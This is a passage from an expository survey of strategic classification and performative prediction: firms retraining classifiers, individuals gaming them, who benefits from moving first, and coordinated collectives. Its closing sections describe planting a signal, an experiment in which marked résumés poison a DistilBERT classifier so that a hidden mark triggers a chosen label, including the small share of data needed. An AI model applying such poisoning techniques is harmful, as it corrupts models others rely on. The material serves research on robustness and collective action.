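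To state this in general, let θ be the firm's rule and μ the behaviour of all individuals taken together. The firm's loss is *L*(μ, θ) and the individuals' loss is *R*(μ, θ), and each side wants its own loss to be small. Write μ_BR(θ) for the individuals' best response to a rule and θ_BR(μ) for the firm's best response to their behaviour. Each order of play then has its own optimum:

- The firm's optimum is the rule θ that minimises *L*(μ_BR(θ), θ).
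- The individuals' optimum is the behaviour μ that minimises *R*(μ, θ_BR(μ)).

Neither side can calculate its optimum in advance, because neither knows the other's loss function. Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated play can still lead to either side's optimum, depending on how quickly the firm updates its classifier.

### A slow firm experiments

A proactive firm can find its optimum by making small random changes to its rule and watching what happens. In epoch *t* it has a working rule φ_t, made up of *d* adjustable numbers. It picks a random direction *u*_t of length 1 and deploys the slightly altered rule θ_t = φ_t + δ*u*_t, where δ is the size of the change. It waits while individuals adapt, measures its loss, and updates the working rule:

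φ_{t+1} = Π[ φ_t − η_t · (*d*/δ) · *L*(μ̄_t, φ_t + δ*u*_t) · *u*_t ].

Here μ̄_t is the individuals' average behaviour during the epoch, and η_t is a step size that shrinks over time. Π replaces any rule outside the permitted range with the nearest rule inside it.

The lender from earlier sections adjusts only its cutoff. Its best cutoff is 620, and near there it misjudges another 0.5% of applicants for each point the cutoff is too high or too low. Say its working cutoff is 630, δ is 5 and η is 4. If it happens to try 635, it misjudges 7.5% of applicants, and the formula lowers the working cutoff by 4 × 7.5 / 5 = 6 points. If it happens to try 625, it misjudges 2.5%, and the formula raises the working cutoff by 2 points. The second step moves away from 620, but the two steps average to a fall of 2 points, so the lender moves towards 620 without learning how hard it is for an applicant to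 raise their score by a point.

Write *F*(θ) for *L*(μ_BR(θ), θ), the firm's loss once individuals have fully responded, and θ\* for the firm's optimum. As τ grows, the firm's total excess loss over *T* epochs has the bound

Σ ( E[*F*(θ_t)] − *F*(θ\*) ) ≤ *C* · √*d* · *T*^(3/4),

where *C* depends on the range of permitted rules, the largest possible loss and the initial settings. The average excess per epoch therefore shrinks at least as fast as √*d* / *T*^(1/4).

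This method is slow, since the firm needs 16 times as many epochs to halve the guaranteed average. A lender that changed its rule every quarter would complete 16 epochs in 4 years and 256 in 64 years. Zrnic and colleagues ran simulations for 50,000 epochs, which would take 137 years at one a day. The bound covers the worst case, though, and they chose this method for its simplicity. A firm that first estimates how individuals respond can sometimes learn faster.

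The proof requires *F* to be convex, so that the firm can't get stuck at a rule that is only locally best. It also requires the losses to be bounded and to change only slightly when the rule or behaviour changes slightly. While a rule is in place, individuals must come close to their best response on average. If they stop short of it, the firm's measurements are inaccurate, and the bound gains an error term. Zrnic and colleagues show that this needn't slow the firm down much if individuals improve their behaviour step by step and start each epoch where they left off. If they started from scratch each time, epochs of a fixed length would leave an error that never shrank.

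### A fast firm refits

A reactive firm has an easier job. It fits its rule to the data individuals are currently producing before they move again, and it can use any training method that reliably finds the best fit. It doesn't need to experiment or to know anything about what individuals want.

The individuals now have to do the learning. Zrnic and colleagues assume that they have no regret, a technical term for a standard of long-run performance. A spammer with no regret can look back over many weeks and find that no single way of writing would have brought noticeably more clicks per week, had he used it from the start. He may have done badly in particular weeks, but the average shortfall disappears with time. In symbols, if θ_R(μ) is the firm's reaction to behaviour μ, then

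(1/*T*) Σ E[*R*(μ_t, θ_R(μ_t))] − min_μ *R*(μ, θ_R(μ)) → 0 as *T* grows.

To compare two drafts, the spammer must account for the firm's reaction to each. He needs to know how many clicks the draft he didn't send would have got with a filter trained on it, and he can't learn this from the filter he actually faced. He can find out by trying different drafts and counting the clicks, provided that the filter's reaction changes gradually as the messages change.

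Under these conditions, as τ and then *T* grow, the individuals' average loss approaches its value at their own optimum, and the firm's average loss approaches that of its best response to that optimum. The proof also requires individuals to adjust smoothly, so that a slightly different history leads to only slightly different behaviour. Unlike the result for the slow firm, this one does not guarantee how long convergence takes.

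Much of the second result follows directly from the no-regret assumption. People who do as well in the long run as the best fixed behaviour, counting the firm's reaction, are by definition doing as well as a leader could. Zrnic and colleagues prove the more informative step without this assumption: individuals facing a fast enough firm are in the leader's position whether or not they behave rationally. For example, a spammer who keeps writing for last week's filter is still the leader, even though he is choosing his messages poorly.

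### When neither side plans ahead

Many firms retrain on recent data without anticipating how people will respond to the new rule, and many people respond to the rule they see without anticipating the next retraining. If θ_t is the current rule, the next rule is the one that best fits the data people produced under θ_t.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this process in 2020 and called a rule performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, restate their condition for retraining to reach such a stable point:

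ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how strongly people respond. If the rule changes by one unit, their data move by at most ε units on average.
- β limits how much the slope of the firm's loss can change when a person's data move by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The larger it is, the less the best rule moves when the slope changes.

A change of one unit in the rule thus moves the data by at most ε, the slope by at most εβ, and the best rule for the new data by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings the rule closer to the stable point. After *t* rounds, the distance is at most (εβ/γ)^*t* times the starting distance.

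Suppose a school predicts the same test score for every applicant, publishes that number as a benchmark, and resets it each year to the latest average. If its loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so only ε matters. If applicants' average is 30 plus half the benchmark, ε is 0.5. A benchmark of 40 then produces an average of 50, which becomes the next benchmark and produces 55, then 57.5, approaching 60. If a higher benchmark instead discourages applicants, so that their average is 120 minus the benchmark, ε is 1. The benchmark then keeps alternating between 40 and 80, and retraining from 40 never reaches the stable point at 60. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter similarly swung between two values.

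Such failures reflect the difficulty of the problem, not just the limits of simple retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point to a precision matching that excess is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in games in general. Researchers don't expect any method to do that quickly in every case. The result holds even with a squared-error loss and people who respond in direct proportion to changes in the rule. Like the hardness results for the standard model, it concerns the worst case. A firm can increase γ by adding a training penalty that restrains the rule, but this may eliminate the stable points worth finding.

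Reaching a stable point doesn't mean that the firm has found its optimum. The lender's cutoff of 610, for example, is stable because half of the applicants who gather there are good borrowers, but it still misjudges 5% of all applicants. The lender would have to announce 620 and wait for applicants to respond before it could see that its mistakes disappear. An experimenting firm tries such changes, while one that only retrains doesn't. (The lender has a whole range of stable points, from 610 to 620. Under Perdomo and colleagues' condition there is only one, but a simple count of mistakes lacks the curvature that the condition requires.)

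Anagnostides and colleagues compare a stable point to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side leads and each side's move is best given the other's. The firm that retrains naively does the same thing as the reactive firm, since both fit their rule to the current data. The two cases differ in how individuals behave. Play can settle at a stable point if individuals respond only to the current rule, or at their own optimum if they learn what the next refit will do.

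### Who sets the pace

Zrnic and colleagues assume that individuals adapt at a fixed pace, which the firm can measure before choosing to update faster or slower. Large online platforms already monitor their data for shifts, and the speed of those shifts indicates how fast users are adapting.

The assumption suits an email provider better than a lender. Users report spam within hours, so the provider can soon retrain on new messages. A lender has to wait much longer to see who repays. In the credit data that Milli and colleagues used, it took 18 to 24 months to establish whether a borrower had defaulted, while an applicant can join someone else's credit card account much sooner. The lender could refit its rule every night, but it would have no outcomes for the people who had just changed their files, so it may have to be proactive.

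The model also requires a wide gap between the two speeds. Both convergence results describe what happens as τ grows without limit, apart from the special case of individuals who continue from where they left off, so they don't cover a filter and a spammer that both change about once a week.

Using μ for everyone's behaviour at once is also a simplification, because it treats individuals as a single player with a single aim. Drivers waiting at the same airport can come close to acting that way, but loan applicants who never meet have no obvious way to coordinate, and a single applicant hardly affects how the firm refits its model.

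Zrnic and colleagues warn that if individuals can also choose how often they update, the two sides compete over timing before the game itself begins. The side that updates less often leads. A provider that retrains monthly could therefore lose the lead to spammers who change their messages every quarter, and might then retrain only once a year. If both sides want to lead, each may keep waiting for the other, and they may never interact.

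The model leaves out the losses that come from waiting. A provider that keeps an old filter lets more spam through, and a driver who stays offline earns nothing, so the side that loses more by waiting will probably move first. There is no contest if both sides prefer the same order, as in some common learning problems where both do better when individuals lead.

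## Why both sides can gain when individuals move first

Zrnic and colleagues proved that, in two standard prediction problems, a firm does at least as well when individuals move first as when it leads, even though it gives up the chance to influence them with its rule. Individuals also do at least as well, and in some cases both sides do strictly better.

### Replying and committing in a zero-sum game

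Suppose a spammer has two message templates and a filter can block only one. Each side would rather move second, because a spammer who knows which template is blocked can use the other, and a filter that moves after the spammer can block the template he chose.

This holds for zero-sum games in general. If individuals want the firm's loss *L* to be as large as possible, then

max_μ min_θ *L*(μ, θ) ≤ min_θ max_μ *L*(μ, θ).

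The left side is the firm's loss when it responds to the individuals' behaviour μ, and the right side is its loss when it commits to a rule θ. The two losses are equal exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium.

The inequality explains why a firm might prefer to move second, but not how both sides could gain, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Most applicants want a better score and don't care whether the firm is right, so the firm's errors are a side effect.

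### A college that predicts grades

The first of the two problems is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a college predicts applicants' later grades from an entrance test. Without coaching, test scores and grades both average 0, and test scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each extra point on the test goes with ‖β‖ extra points in grades, and luck adds noise with variance σ². Coaching can raise each applicant's test score by up to *B* points at no cost, but it doesn't change later grades, so it is gaming.

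If coaching raises everyone's score by *m* and the college gives the test a weight of θ, its loss (half the average squared error) is

*L* = ½ [ σ² + (‖β‖ − θ)² + *m*²θ² ].

The first term is noise, which the college can't avoid. The second grows as the college gives too little weight to real differences between applicants. The third arises because the college overestimates everyone's grade by *m*θ. A lower weight reduces the overestimate but ignores more of the real differences, and the best compromise is

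θ = ‖β‖ / (1 + *m*²).

Coaching therefore raises each applicant's predicted grade by

*m*θ = *m*‖β‖ / (1 + *m*²).

This gain is largest at *m* = 1. Beyond that, the college's weight shrinks faster than the coaching grows. With ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 1, the figures are:

| Points of coaching, *m* | College's best weight | Gain in predicted grade | College's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
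| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

Now let the limit *B* be 2. If the college leads, any positive weight it announces makes more coaching worthwhile, so every applicant takes the full 2 points. The college then does best with a weight of 0.2, at which its loss is 0.90 and applicants gain 0.4. Ignoring the test would remove the incentive for coaching but raise the college's loss to 1.00.

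If applicants lead as a single player, they know that the college will fit its weight to whatever scores they produce. They stop at 1 point, although they could take 2. The college responds with a weight of 0.5, its loss falls to 0.75, and applicants gain 0.5. They also need only half as much coaching, a benefit that isn't part of the model.

The college always prefers less coaching. Applicants prefer more coaching up to 1 point, but beyond that more hurts them too, because it makes the test less useful to the college. When the college moves first, no applicant has a reason to stop at 1 point, because the college has already fixed the weight.

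Zrnic and colleagues prove the same result for any number of features, as long as the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and average zero. ‖β‖ is then the length of the vector of true weights, and individuals do best to shift in the direction of that vector, whoever moves first. If *B* is at most 1, the order makes no difference, because individuals use their whole limit either way. If *B* is larger, individuals who follow do worse the more they can game. If *B* were 10, they would each gain only about 0.1.

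### Why commitment doesn't help the college

A college that retrained without planning ahead would reach the same outcome as one that led. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1, which is right for honest scores. Applicants take 2 points of coaching, and the next fit gives a weight of 0.2. They still take 2 points, so the weight stays at 0.2, a stable point that is also the rule the college would choose as leader.

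Committing to a rule helps a firm only if the rule changes what people do. In this example, applicants take 2 points of coaching at any positive weight, however large or small.

A stable point of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, so in a zero-sum game the order of play wouldn't matter. If applicants only wanted the college to be wrong, they would take 2 points whether they moved first or second, and the college's loss would be 0.90 either way. The improvement to 0.75 therefore comes entirely from applicants' restraint. That restraint is fragile, because at a weight of 0.5 a single applicant who took 2 points would gain 1.0 while everyone else gained 0.5.

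Commitment does have some value if coaching has a cost, because a lower weight then discourages it. Suppose there is no limit, but *m* points of coaching cost an applicant *m*²/2. Zrnic and colleagues didn't work out this version of the linear example, but it follows from the same formulas:

| | Points of coaching | College's loss | Applicant's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| College retrains without planning ahead | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
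| College leads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Applicants lead | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

By leading, the college reduces its loss slightly at the applicants' expense. It still does better when applicants lead, and so do they.

### Accept-or-reject decisions

The second problem is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In Zrnic and colleagues' version, only people whose true label is negative can shift their features. They want to raise their weighted sum, and they all shift by the same amount, up to a limit *B*. For any distribution of honest data, neither the firm nor the individuals do worse when individuals lead.

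The proof for the firm resembles the zero-sum argument. Under any given rule, the shift that raises people's scores most also hurts the firm most. A firm that moves first therefore always faces the worst possible shift for its rule. If it moves second, the shift may be milder, and the firm can fit its rule to that shift.

Individuals who lead can always make the same shift they would have made as followers. The firm's best reply to that shift is the rule it would have announced as leader, so the individuals do at least as well by leading as by following. This argument works only because the rule a leading firm announces is again a stable point.

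The theorem allows ties, so Zrnic and colleagues used simulations to look for strict gains. They generated 100 data points with a single feature, which averaged 2 for positives and −2 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1. The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, and the faster side moved 200 times per epoch.

| Limit on shifting, *B* | 10% positives | 50% positives | 90% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
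| 1 | no gap | no gap | no gap |
| 2 | both do better if individuals lead | both do better if individuals lead | no gap |

"No gap" means that both orders lead to the same outcome in the long run, but both sides still generally did better over the finite run when individuals moved first. The share of positives probably matters because only negatives shift. If negatives make up a tenth of the data, their shifting hardly changes the firm's rule, so they have little reason to limit it.

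In a second set of simulations, individuals could shift by any amount, but shifting had a cost. When the cost was low, both sides did better when individuals led, at every share of positives tested. When the cost was 20 times higher, this advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when the share of positives was 90%.

These simulations confirm that the gains can be strict and that the learning methods find them. They don't test whether real people would hold back, because a single learning procedure chose the shift for everyone.

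### If the firm can subtract the shift

The college in the linear example is at an unusual disadvantage because its formula has no constant term, the fixed number that ordinary regression adds to every prediction by default. Zrnic and colleagues don't discuss what including one would change, but the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the college predicts a student's grade as θ*x* + *c*, where *x* is the test score. If coaching raises everyone's score by *m*, the college can cancel the shift by setting *c* = −θ*m*. It can then keep the weight θ at 1, so predicted grades don't rise and the college's loss is 0.50 for every *m*, the same as if nobody had taken coaching.

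The order of play then makes no difference. If the college leads, it announces a weight of 1 and subtracts 2 points from everyone. Applicants have to take the full 2 points of coaching just to avoid falling behind. If they lead, the college subtracts whatever they add. In both cases its loss is 0.50 and their gain is zero. (If coaching had a cost, applicants who led would take none, while those who followed would pay for coaching that gained them nothing. The order would still matter to them, but not to the college.)

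Adding a constant also removes the gap in the simulations that limited shifting. If individuals shift by *m*, the best weight with plenty of data is then 4 − *m*, the remaining distance between the two groups' averages. By Zrnic and colleagues' measure, individuals gain *m*(4 − *m*), which rises until *m* = 2. They would therefore shift as far as the limit allowed, whether it was 1 or 2, and whichever side moved first.

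But a constant can't cancel a shift that only some people make. Suppose half of the applicants can get coaching that raises their scores by up to 4 points, and the college uses a constant to correct for it.

| | Points of coaching | Coached half | Uncoached half | College's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College leads | 4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.90 |
| Coached half leads | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The college and the coached applicants again do better when the coached applicants lead, but the uncoached applicants now do worse. With a constant term, the average prediction always equals the average grade, so one group's scores can rise only if another's fall. In this version, the college and whoever leads both gain, but individuals as a whole do not.

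### A lender that should lead

The lender with a cutoff is different because its rule strongly affects what people do. When the lender moves first, it makes no mistakes, because its cutoff of 620 deters bad borrowers.

Now suppose all applicants move first, as a single player, and everyone with a true score between 581 and 620 shows exactly 600. Good borrowers lower their scores, which has no cost in the standard model, and bad ones raise theirs at a cost of up to 1.9 units. Slightly more than half of the people at 600 are good borrowers, so the lender makes fewer mistakes by accepting them all than by rejecting them.

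With a tenth of all applicants in every 20-point range, the lender wrongly accepts 9.5% of applicants. Everyone in the group does better than under the cutoff of 620, because the good borrowers no longer have to buy points and the bad ones get a loan for less than it is worth to them. Applicants might find an even better plan, but it would also require the lender to make some mistakes. If the lender made none, applicants could at best get free acceptance for every good borrower, and this plan already gives them that along with loans for some bad ones.

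In Hardt and colleagues' model, the firm can strictly prefer to lead. By following, the lender would give up a cutoff that keeps bad borrowers away. Zrnic and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because it covers different rules and different responses. In their two problems, leading gives the firm no advantage over naive retraining, so it loses nothing by following.

### Later work

*Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) is the closest follow-up to the linear example. Individuals still move first, but the firm's model has one extra, nonlinear feature, which is large for people near the average of the honest data and close to zero for everyone else. In an example with two ordinary features and no noise, individuals shift by 1 when they face the simple model, as before, and by about 3.4 when they face the richer one. The firm's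 average squared error rises from 0.5‖β‖² to about 0.78‖β‖². The paper's formulas also imply that the individuals' gain falls from 0.5‖β‖ to about 0.23‖β‖.

The extra feature helps the firm at any given shift. Individuals presumably shift further because the feature lets the firm partly correct for small shifts, as a constant would, but is almost useless against large ones. A firm that follows can therefore lose by using a more flexible model. Handina and Mazumdar show that a firm that leads can't lose this way, since it can announce a weight of zero for the new feature and get the same response as before. They don't calculate how well a leading firm would do with the more flexible model, so their example doesn't show whether the firm would prefer to lead or follow.

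They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, if neither side leads and the equilibrium leaves room for both to gain, the firm can always improve its own outcome by ruling out some of its possible rules in advance. One condition is that people's behaviour responds to the rule. The college with a fixed coaching limit does not meet this condition, so no commitment helps there.

Zhu and colleagues extend the result for individuals well beyond regression. A population that moves first never does worse than at the stable point it would reach if everyone acted selfishly, because it can always reproduce that behaviour and get the same rule in return. But it gains nothing if its interests are exactly opposed to the firm's or exactly aligned with them. Zhu and colleagues measure the population's gain against the stable point and don't compare the firm's losses. In Zrnic and colleagues'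 two problems, the stable point is also the outcome when the firm moves first, but it may not be for a lender that uses a cutoff.

Much of the later literature still has the firm move first. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats deploying a classifier as the leader's move and people's changes to their features as the followers'. Hutton and colleagues measure regret against the best rule for a firm that leads. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) uses much the same benchmark even though its individuals plan ahead, so it doesn't address whether the firm might do better by letting them lead.

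Zrnic and colleagues compared the two orders only for linear and logistic regression, with individuals who want a higher weighted sum. They left open what happens with other models, aims and costs, and what general conditions make it better to lead or to follow. They said they didn't yet fully understand how the reversed order affects the people being judged, for whom more than the average score may matter.

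## Why one person's foresight achieves little and a group's can steer the model

In the linear example, applicants who move first come out ahead only if they all stop at 1 point of coaching. Each is tempted to take the full 2 points, because one score among thousands doesn't change the college's weight.

Zrnic and colleagues' formula for the weight shows what happens when some applicants hold back and others don't:

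| Share who take 2 points | College's weight | Gain for those who take 2 | Gain for those who stop at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Almost everybody | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Taking 2 points doubles an applicant's gain no matter how many others do it. But once more than two thirds of applicants take 2 points, even those who take them do worse than if everyone had held back. Applicants therefore need to coordinate to use the advantage of moving first.

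### Outsmarting the others

An applicant might hope to do better alone by thinking further ahead. If every job seeker adds the same buzzwords to a résumé, the words soon stop predicting anything, so a shrewd applicant might choose different ones before the employer retrains. Zhu and colleagues study this with level-*k* thinking, an idea from behavioural economics. A level-0 person never changes their file. A level-1 person gives a best response to the current rule, as in the standard model. A level-2 person assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out which rule the firm would fit to their data, and responds to that rule. In general, a person at level *k* believes that everyone else is exactly one step behind, and picks the file *z*′ that makes

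*u*(*z*′, *A*(*D*_{k−1}(θ)))

as large as possible. Here *u* is the person's payoff, θ is the current rule, *D*_{k−1}(θ) is the data that a population at level *k* − 1 would produce, and *A* turns data into the firm's next rule.

One example is the school that resets its benchmark each year to its applicants' latest average, which is 30 plus half the benchmark they respond to. If the benchmark is 40, level-1 applicants respond to it and average 50. Level-2 applicants foresee a benchmark of 50, respond to that, and average 55.

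| Applicants | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All level 1 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Half level 1, half level 2 | 40 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 58.9 |
| All level 2 | 40 | 55 | 58.8 | 59.7 |

All three populations approach 60, but those with deeper thinkers get there sooner. With ε, β and γ as in the earlier condition for retraining to settle, and α_k for the share of people at level *k*, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

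Σ α_k · (εβ/γ)^*k*.

At the stable point, the rule people see is also the one they foresee, so thinkers at every level make the same choice and get the same payoff. Any advantage from reasoning further ahead than others is temporary. A lone applicant can't change the next model, even by predicting it correctly. In the linear example, an applicant who foresees that the weight will drop to 0.2 still does best to take 2 points.

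Zhu and colleagues checked the result on a simulated lender that repeatedly fitted a logistic regression to credit data with ten features. Borrowers could change only their remaining card balance, open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Retraining settled faster when more borrowers were at level 2, but it always ended at the same rule. The borrowers were programmed to behave as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show how far ahead real borrowers think.

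The theorem also requires εβ/γ to be below 1. In the version where a high benchmark discourages applicants, their average is 120 minus the benchmark and the ratio is exactly 1. Level-1 applicants then make the benchmark alternate between 40 and 80. Level-2 applicants who see a benchmark of 40 expect it to rise to 80, so they average 40. The benchmark therefore stays at 40, even though they expect it to rise every year.

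### What a coordinated population can gain

Zhu and colleagues define the benefit of coordination as

*B* = *U*(*h*♯) − *U*(*h*\*),

where *U* is the population's average payoff once the firm has refitted its rule. The plan *h*\* is what people do at the stable point if each looks after themselves, and *h*♯ is the best plan they could carry out together. In the linear example, *B* is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

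The benefit can be much larger when people control the labels, meaning the outcomes that the firm trains on. Suppose an agency predicts how long a cleaning job will take, pays according to the prediction, and trains on the hours that cleaners report. A job takes 3 hours, but the cleaners want the agency to predict 4. One cleaner who reports 4 hours doesn't noticeably change the prediction, so she has no reason to misreport. If they all report 4, the agency predicts 4. Zhu and colleagues measure the payoff by the squared distance from the prediction people want, so the benefit here is 1. The benefit has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of the gap between the true hours and the prediction the cleaners want.

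For more general cases they prove an upper bound. Writing κ for how sharply people's payoff curves as they move from the selfish plan to the joint one, the bound is

*B* ≤ Φ² / (2κ), with Φ = *a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *b*.

- *a* is the average slope of people's payoff at the selfish stable point. It gives the direction in which they would like the rule to move, and how much they would gain from a small move.
- *b* is the average slope of the firm's loss at the same rule once people have switched to the joint plan. It measures how hard their new data pushes the rule.
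- *H* is the curvature of the firm's loss. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the data moves the rule a long way, so people have more influence in those directions.

Φ is large only if people want the rule to move, their data can move it, and the direction they want overlaps with the direction their data can push it.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with three points at the corners of a triangle, each 1 unit from the centre. The points could be towns, with a firm putting its depot at the average of the locations its customers report. Each customer loses the sum of the squared distances from the depot to town 1, town 2 and the town they report. If the reports are evenly split, the depot is at the centre and each customer loses 3. No customer gains by naming a different town, since all three are equally far from the depot. If half the customers agree to name town 1 and the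 other half town 2, the depot moves to the midpoint between them and the average loss falls to 2.25. The benefit is 0.75, compared with a bound of 1.

Φ is zero if what people want has nothing to do with what moves the firm's rule, so they can look after themselves without steering it. It is also zero if the two sides want exactly the same thing or exactly opposite things. In both cases, people's payoff is a multiple of the firm's average loss. That loss has zero slope at a stable point, so the payoff does too, and *a* is zero. Selfish behaviour is already best for the group when the aims are identical, but when they are opposed, people lose whatever they gain by steering the model because they have to show it altered data.

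The proof assumes, among other things, that a population following a blend of two plans produces the same data as one that splits between them. This assumption failed in a second simulation with the credit data, where borrowers could misreport either their age, the feature that mattered most to the lender's model, or their number of dependents, which mattered least. Zhu and colleagues varied how directly the borrowers' aims opposed the lender's. The benefit of coordination still tended to rise and fall with Φ, and Φ correctly predicted which feature gave borrowers more influence.

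### Larger groups can do worse

A plan that everyone follows is unlikely in practice. Suppose that only some of the college's applicants coordinate and the rest take no coaching at all. By the same formula as before, members of a small group gain more each than members of a large one:

| Share in the group | Best amount of coaching | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.92 |
| 25% | 2 | 1.00 |
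| 50% | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed plan, each member gains from a larger group exactly when the members' data moves the rule in a direction they like. Coaching lowers the college's weight, but the members want it higher, so every newcomer hurts the others. The cleaners' reports move the prediction the way they want, so they gain from newcomers. Adjusting the plan to the group's size, as in the table, doesn't change whether growth helps.

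In the credit simulations, when borrowers wanted the opposite of what the lender wanted, group members did best when the group was tiny. A tiny group hardly affects the model, so its members can game it almost as if it were fixed. In another test, the group tried to steer the lender to a particular model. Each plan was designed for a group of a certain size: 30%, 50% or 80% of the people it applied to. Members' payoffs rose until the group reached that size, then fell as extra members pushed the model past the target.

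Larger groups make retraining more stable. If a share α follows a fixed plan and the rest respond selfishly, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose half of the discouraged applicants commit to an average of 60, whatever the benchmark. The benchmark then goes from 40 to 70, 55 and 62.5, approaching 60. Without the commitment, it would swing between 40 and 80 forever.

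### Teaching a recommender what you want

Foresight helps an individual more if the firm tailors its response to that person. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models each user as the leader and the recommender algorithm as the follower. The user decides deliberately whether to accept a recommendation, but how long she then stays depends on impulse. The algorithm's objective is to keep her as long as possible.

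One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Say a calm session is worth 10 to her and a session with the singer is worth 8, but she listens to the singer twice as long. If she accepts everything, the service will keep playing the singer. If she refuses the singer's songs, she gives up 8 now, and the service learns to play calm music, which is worth 2 more to her in every later round. This pays only if her horizon, counting the present round, is longer than 5 rounds. In general, with *r*_b for the value of what she really wants and *r*_a for the value of the temptation, the horizon must exceed

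*r*_b / (*r*_b − *r*_a).

The closer the two values are, the further ahead she has to look. A user with a shorter horizon takes what the service offers and ends up serving the algorithm's aim, even though she moves first. (The condition applies when users with the opposite taste are numerous enough to determine what the service plays by default. If enough users share her taste, steering is easier.)

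A signal that takes a little effort to send shortens the necessary horizon. Suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes her 1 unit of effort. She can press the button and still listen to the singer almost half of the time, which gives her about 4 − 1 = 3 units now instead of 8. She gives up 5 units rather than 8, so a horizon of 3.5 rounds is enough.

The user in Shirali's model doesn't act entirely alone, though. The algorithm learns how her type of user behaves from data on many such people, and the model assumes that they all follow the same strategy. It also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them. Shirali didn't test the model on real users.

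### Planting a signal

A group of people who change their data according to a shared plan, called a collective, can influence a model even if they are a tiny part of the population. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a method called planting a signal. Members add a mark to their files, such as an unusual character in a résumé or an invisible watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the firm to associate with the mark. After training on these files, the firm's classifier should give that label to any file with the mark.

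Let α be the collective's share of the population, *g*(*x*) the file *x* with the mark added, and *y*\* the label that the collective wants. Its success is the share of all files that would get this label if someone added the mark:

*S*(α) = Pr[ *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *y*\* ].

Hardt and colleagues prove that

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) · ξ.

- ξ is the share of honest files that already look like marked ones.
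- Δ is how far *y*\* trails the most common label among those honest files. It is at most 1.
- ε is how far the firm's classifier is from the best possible one. (It is unrelated to the ε in the retraining condition.)

This formula comes from a corrected version of the paper, issued after Etienne Gauthier pointed out a mistake in how the original handled imperfect classifiers.

Suppose a firm trains on a million files and a collective controls 1% of them, or 10,000. Of the other 990,000 files, all honest, one in 10,000 happens to have the mark, which makes 99. In the worst case, all 99 have some other label. The best classifier goes with the majority among files that look the same, so those 99 can outnumber or match at most 99 of the collective's files. The collective therefore succeeds on at least 9,901 of its 10,000 files, or 99%. With an imperfect classifier (ε = 0.1), the guarantee is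 still 98.8%.

The guarantee for this 1% collective depends heavily on how rare the mark is:

| Honest files that carry the mark | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% |

Hardt and colleagues define the critical mass as the smallest share of the population that a collective needs to reach a given level of success. If a mark appears in 1 honest file in 10,000, a collective of about 0.1% of the population is enough to guarantee 90% success.

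Members often can't change their labels, for instance when the firm's staff assign them. In that case, only members who already have the desired label add the mark. The guarantee is weaker, and it requires the desired label to have some chance of occurring with any kind of file. If the other features nearly determine the label, the mark can do little to change the firm's prediction.

A collective can also pool its members' files to learn about the population, which a single user can hardly do. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) uses this to derive a guarantee for finite samples. The model's prediction for a marked version of a file is harder to change when other labels are much more common for that version, and the collective's success rises in steps as it changes the prediction for one version after another. Other collectives may want to remove a signal instead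 of planting one, for example to make the model ignore a sensitive feature.

### A test on freelancers' résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested signal planting on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag résumés with up to ten skills each in software and information technology, using 25,000 of the résumés for training and the rest for testing. The collective marked its résumés by inserting a rarely used dash after every 20 words. The study involved more than 2,000 training runs.

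When members changed both the text and the label, they consistently controlled the model's top prediction with well under 0.5% of the training data, which is fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class:

| Target class | Share of all résumés in the class | Share of all résumés needed, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | about 1% |
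| Web developer | 23% | about 2% |
| Software developer | 50% | about 5% |

Text-only groups of this size got the model to include the target among its predicted skills, but they didn't reliably make it the top prediction. The theory suggests this is because the rest of a résumé usually points strongly to another skill. To check, the researchers assigned random labels to part of the data, which weakened those competing signals. Even a small share of random labels made the text-only method far more successful at controlling the top prediction.

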